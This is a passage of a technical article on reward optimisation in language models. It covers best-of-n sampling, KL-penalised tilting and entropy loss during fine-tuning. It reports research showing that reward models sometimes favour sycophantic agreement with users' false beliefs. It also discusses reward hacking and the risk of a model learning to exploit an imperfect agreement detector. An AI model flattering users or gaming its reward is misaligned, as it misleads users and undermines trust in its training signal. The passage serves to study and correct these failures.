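Shapira and colleagues measured these gaps on questions from SycophancyEval, which adds a mistaken user to standard question-answering tests such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In other prompts, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. These disputes covered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, among others.

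For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving a language model different instructions. Three public reward models with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward. This proportion was slightly higher when the user disputed the model's answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

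The design gives each group enough answers for a stable mean, even if the base model would rarely produce answers from one of the groups. But the answers then don't follow the base model's distribution, on which the theory depends. An instruction to agree may also make the answers more encouraging or less hedged. The researchers acknowledge that a reward model might score answers higher for this style and not for the agreement itself, and they did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. They used two generators to guard against the quirks of a single one.

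The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts what optimisation does. They divided the prompts by whether the mean gap was positive or negative, then applied best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, to a different language model. As n grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. The sign predicted the direction of the change even though the gap came from artificial answers by other models.

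The researchers also compared the second model with a publicly available PPO-trained version of it. Across all prompts, the trained version was more sycophantic. This is weaker evidence because it compares two checkpoints and doesn't vary the optimisation pressure. The result is also slightly puzzling, because the mean gap favoured correction on most prompts. The remaining prompts may have had larger covariances, or the reward used in the PPO training may have favoured agreement more than the study's reward models did.

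### Whether the experiments could have shown a reversal

The best-of-n test supports the first-order prediction of the shift's direction for two large groups of prompts, over the values of n that the researchers tried. It does not test the predicted size of the shift, and a group's trend can hide individual prompts that move the other way. Shapira and colleagues write in their abstract that reward gaps "cause behavioral drift in all the configurations considered". Selecting by reward does cause the drift, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the mean gap from the effects of other differences between the groups' rewards.

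The experiments also did not measure a reversal, and best-of-n sampling is a poor way to look for one. It uses only the ranking of the answers, so a top score of 10 has the same effect as a top score of 2. In the three-score example with equally common groups, the chance that the selected answer agrees is 0.995ⁿ − 0.495ⁿ. This chance rises to 96% at n = 7 and stays above the base rate of 50% until n = 139, when the policy is about 2.3 nats from the base model. The tilted policy, by comparison, reverses at 0.44 nats. A best-of-n experiment with a few dozen answers per prompt would therefore confirm the mean gap's prediction here, even though KL-penalised training at t = 0.5 would contradict it.

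The reward scores could provide more direct evidence. Shapira and colleagues calculated the gap m₁(t) − m₀(t) at tilt strengths from 1 to 100, but the rates they report use only the sign of the mean gap. They also plot one reward model's scores for three randomly chosen prompts and note that the distributions are skewed to varying degrees. A reversal can occur when the scores of agreeing and correcting answers are skewed differently, so the plots make one plausible but don't show that it happens. One of the three prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so some of the supposedly false beliefs are only opinions.

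Sixty-four answers per group are also too few to determine the sign at large t. If 1% of a group's answers have exceptional scores, a sample of 64 misses all of them 53% of the time. In the three-score example, such a sample would suggest that agreement rises at every t. The mean gap, by contrast, would be about seven standard errors from zero. At t = 100, the top of the researchers' range, a single answer that scores 0.1 points above the others outweighs each of them by a factor of 22,000, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which group happened to contain the best answer. The researchers also left each reward model's scores on their original scale, so the same t represents more pressure for a model with widely spread scores.

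### A penalty that doesn't depend on small t

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base model does, they look for the one closest to the ordinary tilted policy πₜ, as measured by KL(π ‖ πₜ). The answer is again a tilted policy, with the same t but with a penalty subtracted from the reward of every agreeing answer. For each prompt, the penalty is

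λ = max(0, (1/t) · log(m₁(t)/m₀(t))).

A penalty of λ multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(−t·λ), and the tilt multiplies them by m₁(t)/m₀(t). These factors cancel when λ = ln(m₁(t)/m₀(t))/t. If the tilt reduces agreement, no penalty is needed.

The formula holds at any t because it contains the exponential averages themselves. For very small t it reduces to the mean gap, or to zero if that gap is negative. A developer who relied on covariance would naturally choose this penalty. In the original three-score example, the mean gap gives a penalty of 0.9, but the correct value is 0.69 at t = 0.2 and zero beyond t = 0.39, so keeping the penalty at 0.9 would be more than necessary. Relying on the mean gap is worse in the swapped example, where it gives no penalty. At t = 1 the correct penalty is 4.4 points, and without it agreement reaches 98.8%.

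The penalty is the same for all agreeing answers to a prompt, so it changes only how often the model agrees. Among the agreeing answers, optimisation still favours those that the reward model scores most highly, which may be the most persuasive ones. The penalty also only holds agreement at its base rate, so a model that endorsed false beliefs half the time before training would still do so afterwards.

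The formula requires estimating two exponential averages for each prompt, which is hard to do by sampling when high scores are rare. Shapira and colleagues consider a separate penalty for each prompt impractical at scale and unlikely to transfer to new prompts, so they also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version keeps average agreement at its base rate, although agreement may rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement, and they warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

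An experiment supports the general approach. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic answers. They subtracted its score from the reward and used best-of-n sampling to select answers from OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, which reduced sycophancy. They chose the penalty's weight so that the original reward still counted for more, and did not calculate it from exponential averages. Their result therefore shows that penalising agreement works, but not that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training. Shapira and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

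## Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimise for reward without training the model, by keeping the highest-scoring of n replies, as Shapira and colleagues did in their sycophancy test. Best-of-n sampling has no KL coefficient and uses only the order of the scores, but it is still exactly a tilted policy, with a different reward in the exponent.

### A tilt by the logarithm of the rank

Let U be a reply's reward rank, the share of the base model's replies to the same prompt that score no higher. The lowest-scoring replies have ranks near 0 and the highest-scoring have ranks near 1. If no two replies have the same score and each has a negligible probability, then U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a random base-model reply, whatever the shape of the reward's distribution.

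The highest of n independent ranks is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the selected reply's rank, n·u^(n−1), where the base model's density is 1. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a reply with rank u by

n·u^(n−1) = n·exp((n − 1)·log u).

This density is a tilt with strength t = n − 1 and reward log U, and the factor n is 1/Z(t). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use the same density to place best-of-n and RLHF in one family of policies that reweight the base model by an increasing function of the reward. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n, notes that best-of-n is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective when the reward is log U.

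The distribution of log U is already familiar. It is never above zero, and it falls short of zero by more than s when U is below exp(−s), which has probability exp(−s). That is the left-skewed exponential reward from the section on skewness. Its normalising constant is the average of Uᵗ, or 1/(1 + t), so

K(t) = −log(1 + t) = −t + t²/2 − t³/3 + t⁴/4 − …

The variance of log U is therefore 1, its third cumulant is −2 and its fourth is 6. The formula tK′(t) − K(t) gives log(1 + t) − t/(1 + t), and substituting t = n − 1 gives

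KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.19 nats at n = 2 and 3.17 nats at n = 64. Once n is large, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

### Why the expansion fails at two samples

For the left-skewed exponential reward, the series for the mean has a radius of convergence of 1. It fails at t = 1, where its partial sums alternate between 1 and 0 while the true rise is 0.5. Here t = 1 means n = 2, so the series fails even for choosing the better of two replies. It converges only for n below 2, and n = 1 is the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, extend the formula to fractional n, but they note that it may not be clear how to sample from such a policy.

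The series for some other features converge slightly further. For the mean of U itself, the limit is n = 3.

### Predicting the mean rank

The mean rank of the selected reply is also its win rate, the chance that it scores higher than a fresh reply from the base model. Gui and colleagues give its exact value, n/(n + 1). The base model's mean rank is 1/2, so the shift is (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)).

The prediction uses the feature's covariance with log U, not with the original score. The average of U·log U is −1/4 and the product of the two means is −1/2, so the covariance is 1/4. The standard deviation of log U is 1. The covariance prediction is therefore (n − 1)/4 in terms of the tilt strength, or √(2·KL)/4 in terms of the distance.

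| Rise in mean rank | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.389 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| Predicted from n − 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 15.75 |
| Predicted from KL | 0.155 | 0.282 | 0.388 | 0.479 | 0.630 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.193 | 0.636 | 1.204 | 1.835 | 3.175 |

The mean rank can rise by at most 0.5, and the prediction from n − 1 exceeds that limit at n = 4. The prediction from KL stays within 9% of the actual rise up to n = 16 and exceeds the limit at n = 20.

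The left skew of log U explains the difference. As n grows, the covariance between U and log U shrinks, which makes the prediction from n − 1 too high. The same skew shortens the distance the policy travels, which lowers the prediction from KL and cancels most of the error. By the formulas for skewed rewards, the leading relative error is t/2 when we use the tilt strength and only √(2·KL)/6 when we use the distance. The near-perfect agreement at n = 8 is partly luck, because the prediction from KL changes from too low to too high there.

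For other features, a developer can often skip the prediction and estimate the result from samples. Given a pool of scored replies to a prompt, they can estimate any feature's average under best-of-n by weighting each reply by n·u^(n−1). The weights never exceed n, so no single reply can dominate a pool much larger than n, but the estimate still becomes noisier as n grows. At n = 64, a pool of 1,000 replies gives about the same precision as 31 independent samples from the best-of-n policy.

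Best-of-n leaves the mixture of replies at each rank unchanged, so a feature such as length can shift only through its relation to rank. Training can also change length among replies of equal rank. Gui and colleagues compared best-of-n with trained models on a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in average length, while most of the trained models changed length more for a similar win rate. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these large differences in length, so KL should be used with caution to predict side effects in real training runs.

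### What ranking protects against

The factor n·u^(n−1) is at most n, so best-of-n never makes any reply more than n times as likely. If one base-model reply in 30,000 shows some behaviour, at most about one in 470 does after best-of-64 sampling. Tilting by the raw reward has no such limit. In the three-score example from the previous section, tilting at t = 1 made the excellent corrections 197 times as likely. Best-of-n would need at least 197 samples to do the same.

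*BOND* conjectures that log U is more robust than the raw reward to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward, because log U depends only on the order of the scores. The argument is sound for errors that change the size of a score but not the order. It does not extend to errors in the order, because with enough samples best-of-n almost always selects from the replies that the reward model ranks highest, whether or not they are good.

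Kwa and colleagues describe a failure for heavy-tailed rewards, in which the KL penalty gives no protection, and note that a bounded reward prevents it. The log rank is bounded, since it cannot exceed zero, but this doesn't limit the raw reward of the selected reply. Suppose rewards start at 1 and the chance of exceeding x is 1/x². No tilt by this reward exists at any positive t, but best-of-n always exists. Its mean reward grows roughly as 1.77·√n, from 2 under the base model to 3.7 at n = 4, 7.1 at n = 16 and 14.2 at n = 64. More generally, if the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−a), with a above 1 so that the mean is finite, the mean reward grows as n^(1/a). Since n grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so does the mean reward.

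Growth is much slower for less extreme tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* considers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to a change of scale, for some positive θ. Its bound on the gain from best-of-n grows as (log n)^(1/θ) for large n. With θ = 1/2, the reward is heavy-tailed and the bound grows as (log n)^2. The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe failure possible under a KL penalty. This result does not apply to power-law tails, like the one in the example above, because they fall too slowly.

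### When the base model repeats itself

The KL formula assumes that every reply has a negligible probability. Many papers treated it as exact for any model until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their proof assumes that the base model has finitely many possible outputs and that each has a different reward. Even under these assumptions, the formula can be inexact because the same output can come up more than once among the n samples.

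Best-of-n returns a given output with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the probability that a base-model sample scores no higher than that output and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. In Beirami and colleagues' simplest example, the base model has two equally likely outputs. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better one, and its KL divergence from the base model approaches log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The usual formula for that divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.17 nats at n = 64.

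The formula is never too low, because it is exact when a random number breaks ties between copies of the same output. The ranks are then uniform again, and the formula gives the divergence for the output and the random number together. Ignoring the random number cannot increase the divergence. Mroueh extends the bound to continuous outputs with a similar argument, which compares the largest of n exponential variables with a single one.

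Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. At n = 64, the error is therefore below 0.1 nats if no output has a probability above about 1 in 80,000. Long replies usually meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't. If the best output has probability ε, then as n increases, the error eventually grows at least as fast as log(nε). For such cases, they propose estimating the divergence from the base model's probability for the selected output. They conjecture that the average of this estimate is still an upper bound on the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random trials support this.

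### Best-of-n against the optimal tilt at equal KL

At a given KL divergence from the base model, no policy has a higher mean reward than the tilt by the raw reward. The table shows how much of the tilt's gain in mean reward best-of-n achieves in four worked examples, ignoring ties and repeated outputs.

| Share of the optimal gain in mean reward | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
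| Left-skewed exponential reward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform reward | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Normal reward | 91% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Right-skewed exponential reward | 66% | 68% | 72% | 75% |

Best-of-n falls furthest short of the largest reward gain possible at the same KL divergence when the reward has a long upper tail, because it uses only the ranking of the replies and not how far the best ones are ahead. For small shifts, the share of that gain it achieves equals the correlation between the reward and its log rank. This is 0.90 for a normal reward and 0.64 for an exponential reward, which has a longer upper tail.

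The first row is exact for every n because the reward is a shifted and rescaled log rank. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, with continuous rewards, this is the only case in which best-of-n and the raw-reward tilt are the same policy. They also calculate the error for d equally likely outputs whose rewards follow the same logarithmic curve. For n ≥ 4, the KL divergence between the two policies is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which is under 0.00002 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

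Best-of-n also matches a tilted policy exactly for pass/fail rewards, which are not continuous. If it breaks ties at random, it preserves the relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones, just as a tilt does. With a base success rate of 1%, best-of-64 succeeds 47% of the time and matches the tilted policy at t = 4.5. Its KL divergence is 1.5 nats, less than half of what the formula gives.

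When there are only a few possible outputs, best-of-n can fall far short of the optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots an example with three outputs, which have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays clearly below the optimum until n is about 50. At n = 2, it achieves two thirds of the optimal gain at the same KL divergence. It raises the probability of the middle output, which is only slightly better than the worst, from 20% to 34%, and that of the best output from 5% to 10%. The optimal tilt raises them to 21% and 16%.

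The paper's remedy is to draw n samples and select one at random with probability proportional to exp(t·r). For a finite set of outputs and a fixed t, the KL divergence from the tilted policy to this "soft" best-of-n policy is at most

log(1 + C/n), where C = Z(2t)/Z(t)² − 1.

The divergence therefore falls in proportion to 1/n, and the paper shows that no faster rate is possible in general. But C can be very large. For a nearly normal reward, C is about exp(t²σ²) − 1, so guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 17 samples at tσ = 1, about 510 at tσ = 2 and about 77,000 at tσ = 3. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit as t goes to infinity with n fixed, where the bound is uninformative.

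Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead randomise the number of samples. They draw one reply plus a Poisson-distributed number of further ones and keep the best. If the reward is uniformly distributed, this policy's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats more than that of the optimal tilt with the same mean reward. They argue that assuming a uniform distribution loses little generality, because one can convert any reward to its rank. The conversion changes the optimal tilt but not their sampling method, so for other rewards their method is close to a tilt by rank, which may be far from a tilt by the raw reward.

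A tilt by rank is the right comparison if the goal is a high win rate, because Gui and colleagues prove that it has the highest win rate at any given KL divergence when rewards are continuous. Best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point at the same KL divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the tilt wins 67.6%.

### Long outputs

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimal tilt, divided by the number of output tokens m, goes to zero as m grows. The tilt has a KL budget of δ nats per token, and n = exp(mδ). They assume that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of bounded contributions from the tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each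 token depends on a fixed number of previous ones, with a reward that is a sum of contributions from adjacent contexts.

Dividing by m makes this a weak form of closeness. For 500-token replies, a divergence of 5 nats between the policies is only 0.01 nats per token. The required n is also enormous unless the budget is tiny. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token reply requires exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, samples.

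Best-of-n can diverge further from the optimal tilt even as it achieves a larger share of the optimal gain in mean reward. Yang and colleagues show that any policy within the same KL budget diverges from the tilt by at most t times its shortfall in mean reward, and by exactly that amount if it uses the whole budget. For a normal reward at equal KL, the divergence is 0.11 nats at n = 4, 0.29 at n = 16, 0.44 at n = 64 and 0.67 at n = 1,000, while best-of-n's share of the optimal gain rises from 91% to 94%. The tilt keeps the reward's standard deviation at σ, but best-of-64 reduces it to less than half of that. *Sample, Don't Search* links n to the tilt strength for normal rewards. It approximates the distribution of the highest score with the Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extreme values, and finds a close fit from about n = 32.

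Yang and colleagues also compared the two policies numerically, without assuming long outputs. With random probabilities and rewards, the divergence between the policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for more than 1,000 possible outputs and n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The choice of rewards may partly explain these small values. In their framework, the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which was random in this comparison. If such probabilities come from rescaling uniform random numbers, the reward is a shifted log rank, for which the two policies should agree almost perfectly.

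Real reward models provide less direct evidence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that the same formula for the gain in true reward fitted both best-of-n and tilting well. But the two policies can still differ greatly when their gains are similar, as the example with a normal reward shows.

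## Loss of entropy and diversity

Policies that earn similar rewards can differ greatly in how varied their replies are. The usual measure of variety is entropy, the average of −log π(y) over a policy's own outputs. It is zero if the policy always writes the same reply and log N if it chooses evenly among N replies. Entropy, unlike the KL divergence, usually has a first-order term, so even light optimisation can change it noticeably. This term is zero only when the reward is uncorrelated with the log-probability the base model gives each reply.

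### An exact identity for entropy

For any output, log π(y) equals log π₀(y) plus log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Averaging both sides under π, reversing the sign and subtracting the base model's entropy gives

H(π) − H(π₀) = −(E_π[log π₀] − E₀[log π₀]) − KL(π ‖ π₀).

This holds for every policy, tilted or not. The bracket is the shift in the average of an ordinary feature, the base model's log-probability for the reply. If optimisation moves the policy towards replies that the base model rarely writes, this average falls, which adds to the entropy. The KL divergence always subtracts from the entropy.

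For the tilted policy, both parts have series in t. To second order,

H(πₜ) − H(π₀) = −t·Cov₀(log π₀, r) − (t²/2)·[κ₂ + k(log π₀,r,r)] + …

The κ₂ comes from the KL series, and k(log π₀,r,r) is the joint cumulant of the base log-probability with two copies of the reward. In general, entropy changes at first order, falling if the base model's more likely replies score better and rising if its less likely replies do.

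Suppose a base model has three outputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats, and that one output has reward 1 and the others 0. If the most likely output has reward 1, the covariance between log-probability and reward is 0.31, so entropy initially falls by 0.31 nats per unit of t. If the least likely output does, the covariance is −0.15 and entropy initially rises.

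| Change in entropy (nats) | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the likeliest output: exact | −0.161 | −0.317 | −0.554 | −0.751 |
| Rewarding the likeliest output: predicted | −0.156 | −0.312 | −0.623 | −1.246 |
| Rewarding the rarest output: exact | +0.077 | +0.147 | +0.177 | −0.319 |
| Rewarding the rarest output: predicted | +0.075 | +0.150 | +0.300 | +0.600 |

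The covariance prediction is accurate to within about 4% up to t = 1. By t = 4, it predicts a loss in the first case that is larger than the base model's total entropy. In the second case, it predicts a gain at t = 4, when entropy is actually below its base level. Entropy in that case peaks at t = 1.67 and returns to its base level at t = 2.93. By t = 4, the output that was rarest under the base model has a probability of 0.86, and further tilting concentrates the policy on it even more.

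### When the loss is second order

The first-order term is zero exactly when the reward is uncorrelated with the base log-probability. The simplest case is a uniform base model, whose log-probability is constant. The first part of the identity is then zero at every t, so the loss of entropy equals the KL divergence. With three equally likely outputs and a reward for one of them, a tilt of t = 0.1 reduces entropy by 0.0011 nats. In the example above, the same tilt towards the most likely output reduces it by 0.032 nats.

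If the base model isn't uniform, zero covariance makes the change in entropy second order but doesn't guarantee that entropy falls. Suppose the output is a normally distributed number and the reward is the number itself. Tilting shifts the distribution without changing its shape, so the entropy stays the same. In the identity, the average log-density falls by t²σ²/2, which exactly cancels the KL divergence of t²σ²/2.

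Entropy can even rise at second order. In one example, one output has probability 0.9 and score 0, and two others have probability 0.05 each and scores of 1 and −1. The covariance is zero by symmetry, but tilting raises the probability of one rare output more than it lowers the other's. At t = 1 the probabilities are 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02, and entropy has risen from 0.39 to 0.47 nats.

The log-probability of a long reply is unlikely to have exactly zero correlation with the reward, and even a small correlation can have a large effect on entropy. This log-probability is a sum over tokens, so it can vary by many nats between replies. If its standard deviation is s and its correlation with the reward is ρ, the first-order change in entropy is −ρ·s·tσ, while the leading term of the KL divergence is t²σ²/2. The first-order change is larger in magnitude when tσ is below 2|ρ|s. With s = 20 nats and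 a correlation of 0.1, that holds up to tσ = 4.

Much of this correlation may come from length, because longer replies usually have lower log-probabilities. A reward that favours length can therefore raise the entropy of whole replies while the model becomes more predictable at every token.

### Other measures of diversity

The variance of a feature, such as length, also changes at first order. Differentiating it with respect to t gives the covariance, under the tilted policy, between the reward and the squared deviation of the feature from its mean. At t = 0 this is the third joint cumulant k(f,f,r), with two copies of the feature and one of the reward, so

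change in the variance of f ≈ t·k(f,f,r).

The spread can shrink even when the average does not change. Suppose half of a model's replies have 300 words, a quarter have 100 and a quarter have 500, and the reward is 1 for 300-word replies and 0 for the rest. Length has zero covariance with the reward, and its mean stays at 300. But k(f,f,r) is −10,000, so at t = 0.2 the formula predicts that the variance falls from 20,000 to 18,000. The exact value is 18,007.

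A third measure is the chance that two independent samples are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Its slope is twice the covariance between an output's probability and its reward, so for small t it changes by about 2t·Cov₀(π₀, r). In the three-output example, this chance starts at 0.54 and initially rises by 0.22 per unit of t if the most likely output gets the reward, or falls by 0.09 if the least likely one does.

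Entropy can indicate a loss of diversity when this measure indicates a gain. If only one output scores 1, entropy falls when that output's probability is above exp(−H), but the chance that two samples coincide rises only when it is above the sum of the squared probabilities, which is never less than exp(−H). For example, if two outputs have probabilities 0.5 and 0.35 and fifteen more have 0.01 each, the thresholds are about 0.25 for entropy and 0.37 for coincidence. Lightly rewarding the output with probability 0.35 lowers entropy because the fifteen rare outputs lose probability, but it also makes two samples slightly less likely to coincide because the two common outputs become more even.

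Two long replies almost never match word for word, so researchers measure diversity with looser comparisons. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the fraction of short word sequences in a model's replies that were distinct. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with four strengths of entropy bonus or penalty. Within these runs, the fraction rose and fell with entropy (average rank correlation 0.88). Entropy therefore tracked variety of wording well, though two differently worded replies may still use the same method.

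### The covariance law for token entropy

Training software usually logs a different entropy, that of the distribution over the next token, averaged over the positions in a reply. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how one training step changes it. After a given prefix (the prompt and the tokens written so far), the model gives each possible next token v a number z(v), called its logit, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z(v)). A step that adds Δz(v) to each logit multiplies each probability by exp(Δz(v)) and renormalises. That is a tilt with Δz as the reward, so the first-order term of the entropy series applies:

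change in token entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v)).

The covariance here is over tokens drawn from the current policy. To predict the change from rewards, we also need to work out Δz. The advantage A(v) is how much better than average the reply scores when it continues with v. If training could adjust every logit separately, a plain policy-gradient step with learning rate η would change the logit of v by η·π(v)·A(v). A natural policy-gradient step, which accounts for how strongly each logit affects the distribution, would change it by η·A(v). The natural step is the small tilt from the opening section, with the advantage in place of the reward. The extra factor π(v) in the plain step makes it move rare tokens much more slowly.

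Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, express the law as a threshold on token probability. Raising a single token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. In the three-output example, exp(−H) is 0.45, so only the output with probability 0.7 is above the threshold.

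A full gradient step also moves the logits of the other tokens, so the threshold becomes a comparison with the policy's average. Entropy falls when a rewarded token's S(v) = π(v)·(H + log π(v)) is above that average. Differences from the average themselves average to zero over tokens drawn from the current policy, so if the advantage is uncorrelated with S, expected entropy doesn't change to first order. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly splits the first-order change into the advantage and a factor that depends only on the token and its distribution.

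In most reasoning tasks, likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the same account. Cui and colleagues read this as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated. The tokens it gives high probability tend to lead to correct answers, and training raises their probability further.

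Jin and colleagues tested positive and negative advantages separately. Their model's token entropy was about 0.37 nats before training. It fell to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and rose to 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. The threshold explains both results because most sampled tokens are likely, and rewarding likely tokens concentrates the distribution while penalising them spreads it out.

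The law describes a fixed prefix, but the logged average entropy also depends on which prefixes the policy reaches. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed replies than in successful ones in all twelve trained models they compared. When they restricted the comparison to questions with enough replies of both kinds, failed replies still had higher entropy in all twelve models, and the confidence interval excluded equality for ten. Suppose token entropy averages 0.2 nats in correct replies and 0.3 in wrong ones. If the success rate rises from 30% to 60%, the overall average falls from 0.27 to 0.24, even if neither group has become less varied.

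### Why tests of the law disagree

Cui and colleagues report that the covariance term and the measured entropy differences "matched exactly". Two later tests reached opposite conclusions about how well the law holds.

Yu and colleagues compared successive checkpoints from eleven training runs of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with four transitions in each run. The covariance had the sign that the law requires in 42 of the 44 transitions. The predicted changes were also close in size to the observed ones, with an R² of 0.937, a slope of 0.993 and a median relative error of 12.7%. Jin and colleagues recorded two versions of the covariance during training, one for plain and one for natural policy gradients, and found that their rank correlations with the change in entropy were generally weak in five training set-ups.

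These experiments tested different parts of the argument. Yu and colleagues calculated the covariance over the full vocabulary using the logit changes that had actually occurred between checkpoints. They were therefore testing whether entropy responds roughly linearly to a given change in logits. They found that it does, even over a large part of a training run, which was not obvious in advance. But the calculation needs the later checkpoint, whose entropy can be measured directly, and it doesn't show that rewards predict the change in entropy.

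Jin and colleagues used advantages instead of the observed logit changes, so their test also depends on the assumed training step. They suggest that the prediction fails because of this assumption. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and carries over momentum from earlier batches. The logit change at one step therefore depends partly on rewards from previous steps.

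Another possible cause of the failure is the assumption that logits move independently. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) assumes that a step on the sampled token hardly affects the logits of other tokens, and calls this a weak assumption. In a real network, all logits depend on the same parameters, so a step on one reply also changes the probabilities of tokens in other replies.

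Measurement noise may also explain part of the weak correlation. If entropy falls by 0.001 nats per step and each measurement has an error of 0.01 nats, the fall is almost impossible to see from one step to the next. Over 100 steps it adds up to 0.1 nats and is easy to see. So a law could predict the trend correctly even if the correlation from step to step is weak.

Jin and colleagues' own comparison of training methods offers some support for the law. Clip-Cov, a method by Cui and colleagues, ignores the gradients of a small set of tokens with high covariance. Jin and colleagues compared it with a version that ignores the same proportion of tokens but picks them at random from those with positive advantages. Final entropy was 0.209 nats with Clip-Cov, 0.058 with the random version and 0.018 with neither, so selecting tokens by covariance preserved much more entropy than selecting them at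 random. Average accuracy on mathematics was between 44.9% and 45.0% for all three.

### How small steps add up

Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that the first-order formula is accurate in practice because the learning rate is around one in a million, which makes the second-order terms of a single step negligible. But the covariance at each step is computed under the policy at that step, so the formula's accuracy for single steps doesn't make the whole run predictable from the base model.

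Small tilting steps show how the covariance changes. After j steps of size η, the logarithm of the policy is log π₀ + jη·r plus a constant. Its covariance with the reward is therefore

Covⱼ(log π₀, r) + jη·Varⱼ(r),

where the subscript j means that the averages are under the current policy. The second term is zero at the start and grows with every step, because outputs with high rewards have already become more likely. If the variance stays roughly constant, the sum of these terms over all steps is about t²·κ₂/2, with t equal to η times the number of steps. That is the leading term of the KL divergence. The total loss due to this term is second order in t, even though each step after the first lowers entropy at first order.

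In the earlier example with three equally likely outputs and a reward for one of them, the covariance under the base model is zero, so it predicts no change in entropy at any t. The true loss at t = 2 is 0.433 nats out of 1.10. If we divide the same tilt into twenty steps of 0.1 and predict each step from the covariance under the current policy, the predicted losses add up to 0.416 nats, which is only 4% too low. The covariance can therefore predict nearly all of the loss, but only if it is remeasured as the policy changes.

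*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) tracked this accumulation in real training by estimating the first-order entropy change for every sampled token and summing the estimates at each step. For the first 50 steps, the sum was strongly negative and entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero. The sum then approached zero too. Only the early part is good evidence for the law, because each token's contribution in the paper's formula approaches zero as the model becomes almost certain of the next token, so the sum has to approach zero after entropy has collapsed.

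Other runs also lost most of their entropy early. Cui and colleagues trained eleven models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps. They set the KL coefficient to zero, so no finite tilt strength described where training should end.

Cui and colleagues could still forecast accuracy, but from the run itself. In experiments without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, accuracy followed the curve

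accuracy = −a·exp(H) + b.

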